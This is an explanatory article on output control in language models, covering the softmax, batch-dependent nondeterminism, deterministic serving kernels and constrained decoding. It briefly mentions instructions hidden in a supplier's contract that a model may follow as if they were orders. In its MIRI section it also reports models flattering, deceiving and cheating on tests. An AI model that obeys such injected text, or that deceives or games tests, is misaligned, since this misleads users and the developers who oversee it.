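# Can language models produce controlled outputs reliably? What lies in the models and what in the products built on them

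## What output control means, and the claim that the product is at fault

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a passage, computes how likely each possible next word is, adds one, and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models, and businesses also build the models into their own software, where the text may go to another program before a person reads it. Such software needs answers with properties set in advance, such as a certain layout, a certain length, or the omission of certain subjects. Output control is the ability to specify such properties and get them. Language models often return the wrong format, skip an instruction, or answer the same question in two ways. People who work with them disagree about whether the fault lies in the models or in the products around them.

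### One request from end to end

A small company might offer software that reads supplier contracts and shows the customer three risks in each. For every contract, the software sends a language model a request that ends "list three risks, as JSON, under 50 words". JSON is a plain-text format that programs use to exchange data, with curly brackets, quoted names and commas in fixed places. If a bracket is missing, the program that receives the answer usually rejects all of it, even though a person could still read it.

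The company's application sends the request in two parts. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions ("You review contracts for small firms") and comes before the user's message, which has the contract pasted in. Software at the provider, the company that runs the model, joins the two parts into one text using a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where each speaker's part begins. It then splits the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads and writes. The system prompt, the request and the contract are now a single sequence of tokens, distinguished only by the markers. The model treats an operator's instruction differently from a similar-looking sentence in the contract because of its training, not because the software enforces the distinction.

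The tokens then pass through the weights, the numbers that make up the model, of which a large model has many billions. These are set in two stages of training. Pretraining adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations, and then usually by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more probable when people, or another model standing in for them, score them highly. After that the weights stay fixed, so the contract company's request and a teenager's homework question run through the same ones.

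What comes out is a list of logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$

In this formula, $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose only three tokens have a real chance of starting the answer: the curly bracket that the JSON needs, with a logit of 5; the word "Here", as in "Here are three risks", with 4; and the mark that opens a code block, with 3. At a temperature of 1, the bracket has a probability of about 67%, "Here" 24% and the code mark 9%, so about one answer in three starts with the wrong token.

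Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the bracket's probability to 87%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Constrained decoding forbids, at each step, the tokens that would break a given format, so it would rule out "Here" and the code mark and leave the bracket with 100%. If the logits of the bracket and "Here" were swapped, greedy decoding would fail the same way every time by producing "Here", while constrained decoding would still produce the bracket.

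The chosen token is added to the text and the computation runs again for the next one, until the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. Early tokens matter a lot because the model continues from whatever is already there, including its own mistakes. Prefill uses this by having the developer write the first words of the answer, such as the opening bracket, which the model must then continue.

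All this arithmetic runs on serving hardware, usually graphics processors that handle requests from many customers in one batch. A system has batch invariance if a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the hardware computes with it. Results also depend on rounding, which varies with the format in which the machine stores its numbers. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out which format several commercial products used from their logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens, which some interfaces return along with the text. A logprob is a logit minus a constant shared by every token at that step, so they searched for a constant that, added back to 20 logprobs, turned them all into numbers that a given format can represent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while the newer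 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can only represent multiples of one eighth, so logits of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20, and two tokens that differed slightly are now tied. None of these models is current any more, but providers still choose a number format for every model they serve, and that choice can affect the text.

The answer travels back through the API, the programming interface through which developers use a model they do not host. The API determines what the company can request (a temperature, a format, a maximum length) and what it gets back (text alone, or text with logprobs). The provider may also run filters that block or replace incoming or outgoing text. Finally, the application reads the JSON and displays three risks. If the company used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run with full access, it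 could run all of these stages itself.

A failure that a user sees may have started in the model or in the product built on it. For example, if the last bracket is missing, the model may have left it out, or a length limit may have cut it off.

### Four meanings of control

People use the word "control" for at least four things. Repeatability means that the same request gets the same answer each time. Form means that the answer has the right format, here valid JSON. Instruction following means that the answer does what the request spelled out, here listing three risks in fewer than 50 words. Behaviour, the broadest, means that the model does what the people who trained it and the people who built the application want, including in situations that no instruction covered. Here, the risks should be real, and the model should not invent a clause, flatter the customer, or follow instructions hidden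 in the supplier's contract.

A system can easily provide one of these without the others. Greedy decoding on deterministic hardware can return the same invented clause every time. Constrained decoding can guarantee correct brackets and commas, and even exactly three entries if the format prescribes three, but all three may be nonsense. An answer can also follow the request exactly and still be something the product's makers would not want a customer to see.

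They also have to be checked in different ways. Comparing two runs can reveal a lack of repeatability, but agreement between them proves little about the thousandth run. A parser, the part of a program that reads a format, can check form in milliseconds. Counting words is also easy, but checking an instruction like "mention only serious risks" requires a judge. No test of behaviour is complete, because the most worrying cases are the ones nobody thought to include.

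Researchers who borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems, use two narrower terms. An output is reachable if some input produces it from a given starting prompt. A set of outputs is controllable if each is reachable from all or nearly all starting prompts. Under both definitions, the input may be one that no developer would think of writing.

### The case against the product

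The complaint that companies cannot control their models goes back to the first weeks of ChatGPT. By December 2022 critics were pointing out that its maker, OpenAI, had trained it not to give certain answers but users were getting them anyway. A year later *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the available techniques as "more like sledgehammers than scalpels".

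*Don't Blame the Model*, an essay by Sruly Rosenblat, shifts some of the blame for unreliable output from language models to the products built on them. Rosenblat is a researcher for the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). The essay first appeared in the project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum. The technology publisher O'Reilly, whose founder Tim O'Reilly co-directs the project, republished it in 2026. The newsletter regularly covers what AI companies disclose and what they withhold, and the essay approaches reliability from that angle.

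Rosenblat accepts the familiar complaints about language models. Small changes in a prompt can change the answer a great deal, repeated prompts get contradictory answers, outputs stray from the requested format, and it is hard to tell how confident the model was. But the way models generate text provides the technical means to reduce these faults. Any system that computes logits can report logprobs, and any system that picks tokens one at a time can forbid some of them or continue from words that the developer wrote. People who run open-weight models already use these controls. The large providers leave them out of their APIs or offer limited versions, although many would cost almost nothing to provide. Rosenblat therefore calls withholding them "a policy choice, not a technical limitation".

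Providers have reasons to withhold these features. Logprobs and full records of a model's reasoning make distillation (training a rival model on a strong model's outputs) cheaper. Attackers can exploit prefill, and most customers only want a simple chat interface. Rosenblat gives these reasons some weight and proposes that providers keep the simple interface and add an advanced one, since OpenAI and Google already run more than one. This would suit customers who want simplicity, but it would do much less to prevent distillation, because a rival could also sign up for the advanced interface.

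The essay contains no experiment, so Rosenblat does not measure how many errors disappear when a model's controls are restored. Rosenblat argues instead from how the controls work, and this argument fits some of the complaints better than others. Constrained decoding fixes format directly. Logprobs can show that two tokens were nearly tied, which lets an application flag the answer or call in a person, but they do not remove the tie. None of the listed controls would stop a small rewording from changing the answer.

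The title also suggests a stronger claim than the text supports. Rosenblat writes that the reliability problems do not come *only* from the models. The stronger claim, that the model is never at fault, implies that every failure would vanish once a developer had the weights and all the controls. A single open-weight model that kept inventing clauses under those conditions would refute it. Rosenblat's weaker claim is consistent with any number of such models, because it requires only that some failures disappear when the interface changes.

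Users sometimes conclude on their own that the product is at fault. *Prompting or Negotiating* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026) describes a contributor's long session with a public chatbot, which felt less like prompting a model than negotiating with an interface managed by the vendor. That may well be a fair description of the experience, but users of a public chatbot see only the final output. The resistance could have come from a hidden system prompt, a filter, or the model's weights.

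### The case against the model

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, attributes the problem to the models. Its 2026 memo, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, starts with how models are made. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves they can look for the line responsible. A model's weights come from an automated process that "grows" them, and the result is too complex for anyone to inspect it and see why the model gave a particular answer. Developers are left to try a change, see what happens and patch what they find, as xAI did when it adjusted the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without fixing the underlying cause.

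These developers include companies such as xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold their own models' weights and so can read every logprob, prefill any answer, and choose the decoding method and the hardware. Their difficulties are a problem for the product view because a feature missing from the public API cannot explain them.

However, MIRI's examples nearly all concern behaviour, such as flattery, deception and cheating on tests, and have little bearing on whether a contract company can get valid JSON. They are also selected bad cases, which prove that failures happen even to people with full access but don't show how much control remains. To judge whether "very limited ability" is accurate, one would need to know how often the same models behave as their makers intended. These rates matter less in the debate about superintelligence, which the memo addresses, because a single failure there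 might be one too many, but they are nearly all that matters to the contract company. Rosenblat and MIRI contradict each other less than their titles do, because Rosenblat is mostly concerned with form and visibility and MIRI with behaviour.

Some engineers argue that unreliability is fundamental to how language models operate. A model's weights are a compressed statistical summary of its training text and cannot hold all of it exactly. Decoding usually involves random sampling, so a model that states a fact correctly with 99% probability gets it wrong about one time in a hundred. A request can be phrased in countless ways, and even without randomness a model may succeed on 99% of the phrasings and fail on the rest. Instructions and data arrive in the same sequence of tokens, so a model may follow a sentence in a contract as if it were an instruction. These engineers advise treating the model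 as an organisation treats fallible staff, by checking its work, restricting its access and planning for occasional failures.

Part of this is easier to remove than the word "fundamental" suggests. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness in decoding. The gaps between phrasings are harder to remove because they are in the weights. Still, explaining why present models fail doesn't prove that every model must. If better training shrank the 1% to a thousandth of that, the failure might be just as fundamental but far less troublesome. In 2023, Ji and colleagues distinguished between how often a model produces undesirable text and whether it will ever produce any.

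### Sorting failures by what removes them

Arguments about fault are hard to settle partly because one bad answer can have several causes. It helps to ask what would have to change to prevent the failure.

| Kind of failure | What has to change | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Product-level failure | The serving, the decoding or the access. The weights stay the same. | A length limit in the API cuts off the last bracket. |
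| Model-level failure | The weights, through more training or a switch to another model. Full access to the present weights is not enough. | The model presents harmless clauses as risks, however anyone serves or decodes it. |
| Fundamental limit | The kind of system, or the demand itself. Every model of the kind must fail, whatever its training. | A possible candidate: a guarantee that no wording in any contract can ever mislead the model. |

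A test for whether a failure is product-level has to keep the request fixed. If a developer rewrites a prompt five times and the sixth version works, that may be enough for the developer's purposes, but the model still fails on the first five. Removing a hidden system prompt added by the provider, by contrast, changes the developer's access to the model while leaving the request and the weights the same, so a failure that disappears with that prompt was product-level.

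Habits from post-training can be confusing to classify. A company may train an assistant to open with a friendly sentence and put its code in code blocks because that suits a chat window. The reason for the habit then lies in the product, but the habit counts as model-level because it is in the weights, and anyone who downloads the model will get it too. A failure that the habit causes may still be product-level. If "Here are three risks" breaks the contract software, and constrained decoding over the same weights removes the phrase, then the broken JSON was a product-level failure caused by a model-level habit.

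Sorting failures this way also requires access to the model. A developer can change how an open-weight model decodes while keeping its weights fixed and see how the output changes, but only the provider can run that experiment in full on a closed model. An outsider who gets broken JSON from an API often can't tell which part of the system failed, so both camps can cite the same failure as evidence.

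## Why the same prompt can return different answers

At a temperature of 0, decoding involves no chance, and the weights don't change between requests. If the contract company sends the same contract twice with the same instructions, it should get the same three risks in the same words, but often it doesn't. Anthropic has warned developers in its API documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware with vLLM or SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, see the same variation, so the API can't be the only cause.

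### Sums that depend on their order

The variation begins with addition, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Computers usually store fractions in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1234, rounds that to 1230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1238, which it rounds to 1240. The totals differ by 10, although the machine followed its rules correctly both times.

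Real formats keep more digits but have the same weakness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. On an ordinary computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to so large a number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines also took eight numbers that cancel out exactly and added them in 10,000 random orders, which gave 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

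The fewer digits a format keeps, the larger these differences get. The 16-bit format BF16 keeps only two or three decimal digits. Engineers commonly limit the differences by keeping running totals in a 32-bit format, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). Extra precision makes two runs less likely to differ, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that it can't guarantee they agree, because no floating-point format can represent every number exactly.

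### From a busy server to a different word

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. Rounding errors would be the same on every run if the machine always added these products in the same order, so something must change the order between runs.

Timing differences between the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) are a common explanation for varying answers, but they are not normally the cause. A GPU has many cores working at once, and in some operations the order in which numbers are added depends on which core finishes first. The computation that generates text normally contains none of these operations. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit every time.

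Thinking Machines traced the variation to the size of the batch instead. Suppose the contract company sends its request at three in the morning, when the server has four other requests and the batch is small, and again at noon, when it has 200 and the batch is large. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small program for the GPU that divides up its work according to the batch size. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split the sums. A sum of 100 numbers becomes five sums of 20, which five cores compute at the same time and then combine. Engineers call adding up a list a reduction, and splitting it changes the reduction order.

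The totals now differ slightly, and the differences pass through the model's remaining layers to the logits. No text leaks from one customer's request into another's. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would give the same answers again. But the contract company can't see or control how busy the server is, so the result looks random to the company. Thinking Machines expects the same effect on processors other than GPUs.

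A small change in the logits usually has no effect on the text, because the highest logit stays the highest. The text can change when two competing tokens have almost equal probability, a point made even in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which opposes deterministic inference. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) observed such a change in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. At the 280th step of an answer, one logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, and two competing tokens swapped ranks. That difference of one eighth is the smallest that the BF16 number format allows for values of this size.

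Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington ran 350 requests through the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second. They compared the two answers to each request token by token. The answers typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further stretch in which the tokens at the same positions matched.

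### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines measured the whole effect on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion weights. The team collected 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, at temperature 0. The answers included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, up to a sentence giving Feynman's date of birth. From token 103, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a problem. The remaining differences arose later in the text, each from another near-tie.

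The team then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, ran the prompt another 1,000 times, and got the same answer every time. The weights, prompt and temperature had not changed, so the earlier variation was an unusually clear example of a product-level failure.

Variation may matter more when another program acts on the output than when a model writes eighty versions of a short biography. Qi and colleagues looked at 188 test questions in which a model has to call a function, which means sending another program a request with the details it needs. Changing the layout of the batch changed the call for two of the questions, or about 1%. A company could easily miss changes that rare in testing, but would see them in a month of traffic. Whole answers vary far more often than function calls. Across five open-weight models and three types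 of GPU, pairs of runs that differed only in the other requests in the batch gave identical text 53% of the time under ordinary batching.

The same researchers also found an exception to the batch explanation. On an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, Qwen3-8B gave two or three different texts in four runs even though it was handling a single request, so the batch size could not have changed. The variation stopped when they turned off the routine from Nvidia's cuDNN library that computes attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. Thinking Machines' claim that the computation repeats exactly under a constant load is therefore true of most kernels but not all those in use. Moving to another type of GPU, or splitting the model over a different number of GPUs, can also change the text.

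### What identical answers cost

A batch-invariant kernel cannot switch to the fastest method for each batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used a single configuration for all sizes, which made it about 20% slower than Nvidia's own library. Attention was harder because a long conversation can produce a sum so long that it has to run on several cores. The usual approach is to split the sum into as many equal parts as there are cores to fill, say 1,000 entries into four parts of 250, so the number of parts changes with the load. Thinking Machines instead fixed the size of the parts at 256 entries, which gives three full parts and a remainder of 232 whatever the load.

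Thinking Machines measured the overall slowdown by serving Qwen3-8B from one GPU and requesting 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The company had put little effort into speed and described the result as usable, but a provider that needed 60% more time per request would need many more GPUs.

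Gond and colleagues think this is the wrong trade-off for a real service, mainly because it slows every request in the batch. With 11 ordinary requests running, their server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch through the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a similar loss, up to 52%, for SGLang's deterministic mode with Llama-3 models on H100s. Most chat users don't need identical answers, unlike people who audit models or test software.

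LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' system, therefore lets the server generate tokens in the ordinary way and checks them afterwards. It periodically recomputes a stretch of recent tokens, typically 32 to 64, in a batch of fixed shape, which keeps the reduction order fixed too. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If they don't, it rolls back to the last token that matched and continues from there. Checking is faster than generating because the model can process all the tokens in a stretch at once but has to generate them one after another. More than half of the requests finished without a rollback. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check, while users who do need it wait briefly for each stretch to be checked.

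A system can also fix the shape of a batch from the start. *CoRun* (2026) takes this approach and argues that full batch invariance is stronger than necessary. It processes each prompt separately and then generates answers in a batch with a fixed number of places, filling the empty ones with padding. With few users, most of the computation in the batch is wasted on padding. BlockLock, the method of Qi and colleagues, still processes prompts together but pads each of them to a set width, so that the kernels receive the same shape whatever else is in the batch. In tests with four requests at a time, it took 5% to 7% longer on average than standard vLLM, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long as standard vLLM. Padding adds more time when prompts differ a lot in length, and in one test group it added 43%. Answers are also no longer guaranteed to match if the operator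 changes the batch size, whereas batch-invariant kernels allow such changes.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the most direct answer to the complaint about speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its open-weight models of that name, describes batch-invariant kernels the company wrote for both training and serving. For attention, it uses two kernels. One keeps each sequence on a single unit of the GPU. The other spreads a sequence over several units when some would otherwise be idle, but adds in exactly the same order. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible and says its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual split method in most major cases.

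These are a company's claims about its own kernels, but they don't contradict the losses that Gond and colleagues measured. Gond and colleagues tested general-purpose kernels and allowed that faster ones might be possible with a lot of work on each model and type of hardware. DeepSeek did that work for one family of models. Other operators can't simply copy it for whatever model they serve, so the speed lost to determinism depends heavily on how much engineering has already been done for that model and hardware.

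DeepSeek had a reason of its own to make the effort. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another uses them to adjust the weights. If the two programs round differently, the model trains on answers that don't quite match its own probabilities. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, a training run with this mismatch collapsed partway through, while a run in which both programs agreed to the last bit stayed stable. (A standard statistical correction also kept it stable.)

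### How far the deterministic modes reach

By 2026 both vLLM and SGLang offered a mode for repeatable output, yet nobody had written down exactly what such a mode should guarantee. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, supplied a definition. It starts from a configuration, which comprises the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that affects the values. For a request $r$ in a run $T$ of the system, $\mathrm{view}_r(T)$ is the list of what the request receives, with the full set of logits and the chosen token at each position. The system is deterministic if, for any two runs $T_1$ and $T_2$ with the same configuration, and any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

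$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$

where $\preceq$ means "is the beginning of". In other words, if one answer has reached 200 tokens and the other 300, the first 200 must agree, and so must every bit of the logits behind them. The sampler state includes whatever random numbers the decoding uses, so the definition also works at temperatures above 0.

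This definition rules out other sources of change besides batch size. A server may process a long prompt all at once or in chunks. It may process the same words as part of a prompt or as text that the model has just written. It may also reuse stored results when two requests begin with the same words, as they do when a company puts the same system prompt before every contract. Qin and colleagues tested all of these on one GPU with two open-weight models, Llama 3.1-8B and Google's Gemma 3-4B, using random prompts with lengths chosen to fall near the points where servers switch methods.

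On the Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced logits that all agreed to the last bit in every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode did too with one attention kernel, but with the other the logits matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between read and written text. On Gemma, neither mode passed any of the four tests. The table below gives the number of comparisons that matched out of the number made. FA3 and Triton are the two attention kernels.

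| Gemma 3-4B | Different batches | Prompt in chunks | Read or written text | Reused results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 70/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 3/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (Triton) | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| SGLang, standard | 81/296 | 42/90 | 5/384 | 2/14 |
| SGLang, deterministic (FA3) | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
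| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |
| Vosti | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |

This happens partly because some of Gemma's layers use only a limited window of preceding text. The FA3 kernel checks the longest request in the batch to determine whether it must enforce that window, so one long request from another user can change the method for every request in the batch. Because of small details like this, a mode can pass every test on one model and fail on another.

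The figures look worse than what users would experience, because a single differing bit anywhere in the logits counts as a mismatch, and most such differences never change a token. Qin and colleagues didn't count changed tokens in these tests, and they say a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Still, 5 matches out of 384 is probably fewer than a developer would expect after turning on a "deterministic" mode.

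Vosti, a serving program written by the same team, fixes the choice of kernels when it starts and never changes it under load. It reuses stored results only if the earlier tokens match exactly. Vosti passed all 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, 5,488 in total. Because testing could not cover every possible batch, the researchers also wrote two machine-checked proofs, one showing that the scheduling and storage can't affect the logits and the other that the kernels add in the same order. The proofs assume that some components work correctly, including the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU instructions.

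Vosti generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the standard modes of both programs. Its disadvantage is larger when reading long prompts. Strict determinism is therefore possible on current hardware for the models tested, but it reduces speed.

### What commercial APIs offer

A company that uses a closed model through an API can't choose the kernels that run it. For a while OpenAI offered a partial substitute, a "seed" setting introduced in November 2023 that it said would make outputs "mostly deterministic". A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws used in decoding, so two requests with the same seed get the same draws. Each answer also came with a "system fingerprint", a code that changed when OpenAI changed the model or the system that ran it.

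Neither the seed nor the fingerprint accounts for the batch. In the contract example, the curly bracket had a 67% chance of starting the answer, so a draw between 0 and about 0.67 selects it. If the draw falls very close to that limit, a tiny shift in the logits can change whether the bracket is selected, even with the same seed. The fingerprint identifies the system but doesn't record how many other requests it was processing at the time. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, accordingly told customers that answers could vary even when the seed and the fingerprint were the same, and that longer answers varied more.

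OpenAI has since begun to retire both the seed and the fingerprint. Its current API reference, *Create chat completion*, marks them as deprecated, meaning they still exist but developers should stop relying on them, and adds that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It recommends a newer interface, called Responses, for new projects. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user noted that Responses had no seed setting and asked what to use instead. Anthropic has gone further than its old warning about temperature 0. Its release notes for Claude Opus 4.8 list an error for any request that changes the temperature from its default.

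None of these three companies promises that the same request will get the same answer, though the research doesn't show that they couldn't. DeepSeek's report suggests that a provider with full control of its kernels can make them batch-invariant with little loss of performance, and LLM-42 would let a provider charge extra for the few requests that need repeatability. For now, a company that needs exact repeatability has to run an open-weight model itself, test the deterministic mode on that model, and avoid changing the GPU or the software afterwards.

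### What a repeatable answer leaves open

An output can also be repeatable without being correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that gave every token a logit of zero and always chose the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition of determinism. Their proofs show that Vosti gives the same output every time, but not that it computes what the model's designers intended or that the model's answers are true.

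Determinism can hide how close the model was to giving a different answer. With ordinary kernels, the split at token 103 showed that the model had two almost equally likely continuations. With batch-invariant kernels, the near-tie is still there in the logits, but all 1,000 answers continue the same way, so their agreement is not a sign of confidence. Mistaking it for one matters little when the choice is between Queens and New York City, but it would matter more if the two tokens were "may" and "must" in a summary of a contract.

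The guarantee also applies only to one exact prompt. If the contract company tests its software on 200 old contracts with a deterministic server, it can run the test again next month and know that any change in the results comes from something it changed itself. This makes bugs much easier to find. But a new contract is a new input, and so is an old one with a reworded sentence. The model may give a quite different answer to the new input, and then return that same answer every time.

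## Forcing an output format by restricting the tokens

A deterministic server can return the same broken JSON every time. Constrained decoding prevents broken JSON by blocking the tokens that would violate the format. But it can change the content of the answer, and researchers have argued since 2024 about whether it makes models worse at reasoning.

### How the mask works

The developer starts with a formal description of the output. For the contract company, this would be a JSON schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and what each may contain. The schema might require one field, "risks", holding a list of exactly three pieces of text. The software that enforces the format, called an engine, compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid string and no others.

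Generation then runs token by token as usual, with one extra step that *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. An incremental parser, which can work on unfinished text, takes what the model has written so far and returns the tokens that may come next. A token qualifies if at least one valid string begins with the text so far plus that token. The engine sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1 again. Then it picks a token by whatever decoding method the developer has chosen, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If $p$ is the model's probability and $V(x_{<t})$ is the set of tokens that may follow the text $x_{<t}$, the new probability $q$ is

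$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \dfrac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \in V(x_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in V(x_{<t})} p(v \mid x_{<t})$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the legal tokens before the engine removed the others, a step engineers call masking.

In the contract software, the mask leaves almost no choice at first, because the answer has to open with a curly bracket, the field name, a colon and a square bracket. Within the quoted text of each risk, nearly every token is allowed. After the third risk, the mask blocks a comma, so the list has to close. The model can end its answer only after the last bracket.

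Doing this quickly is hard because tokens rarely match the units of a grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a formula language with the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". After the model has written the tokens "b" and "v", the parser does not yet have a complete operator, but the lexer, which reads individual characters, has already narrowed the possibilities to those three. Checking the whole vocabulary this way at every step would be slow. The method in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) therefore computes in advance which sequences of grammar units the tokens can form, leaving the parser less to check during generation.

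Masking requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step. OpenAI's API didn't return these in 2023, so outside developers couldn't apply their own mask. Providers that now offer fixed formats run the masking on their own servers.

### What the guarantee covers

The mask guarantees only that the output has the right format, not that its content is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a small model that had to book a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The constrained output was valid and had the right date, time, attendee and topic, but the duration was 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept it and book three hours.

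The mask also doesn't guarantee a complete answer, because a model can keep writing inside a string until it hits the length limit. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models a puzzle that required them to reason inside a JSON field. With masking on, Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model that solved the puzzle, produced JSON that parsed only 93.8% of the time. A masked answer can fail to parse only if it stops early or the engine has a fault. The standard setting limited reasoning to 600 tokens, so the more likely cause is that the model ran out of tokens.

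The JSON Schema standard includes many features, such as text patterns, number ranges and references from one part of a schema to another, but an engine may support only some of them. If a schema uses an unsupported feature, the engine can reject the schema or, worse, accept it and ignore that rule. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six engines on schemas from various sources and measured these two failures separately. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts, empirical coverage is the share for which its outputs are valid, and the compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. An engine that accepted 90 of 100 schemas but gave valid output for only 72 would have a compliance rate of 80%. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* also reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs. A developer with an unusual schema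 therefore needs to test the engine on that schema and still validate the finished output.

### How masking distorts the choice

Suppose the contract company also wants a label for the main risk, and its schema allows only "late delivery" and "failed delivery". Without that restriction, the model would most likely label one contract "late payment". Assume each word is one token. The model starts with "late" 90% of the time and "failed" 10% of the time. After "late", it almost always continues with "payment", and with "delivery" only 1% of the time. After "failed", it continues with "delivery" half the time.

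Both first words can begin a valid label, so the mask allows both, and the answer starts with "late" 90% of the time. After "late", the mask allows only "delivery", so the engine raises its probability from 1% to 100%. The company therefore gets "late delivery" for 90% of its requests.

If the company instead uses no mask, asks the same question 1,000 times and throws away every invalid answer, it gets "late delivery" 9 times on average (0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000) and "failed delivery" 50 times (0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000). "Late delivery" makes up 9 of the 59 valid answers, or about 15%. Masking has made the less probable label the more common one. Greedy decoding doesn't correct this, because with the mask it always picks "late" and then "delivery".

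This happens because the mask checks whether a valid ending exists but not how likely the model is to write it. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a mask. When they imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share of answers ending in 1 fell to 30%. About half the time the model started with 0, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000, which ends in 0 instead of 1.

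### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues gave the name grammar-aligned decoding to the task of producing only valid strings while keeping them in the proportions the model itself would give them. The correct probability for each token is

$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{valid}) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot c(x_{\le t})$

where $\propto$ means "in proportion to" and $c$ is the expected future grammaticality, the probability that the model would finish with a valid string if it continued freely from that point. In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after "late" and 0.5 after "failed". The two products are 0.009 and 0.05, which gives the 15% and 85% of the experiment without a mask. Masking amounts to setting $c$ to 1 wherever it is above zero.

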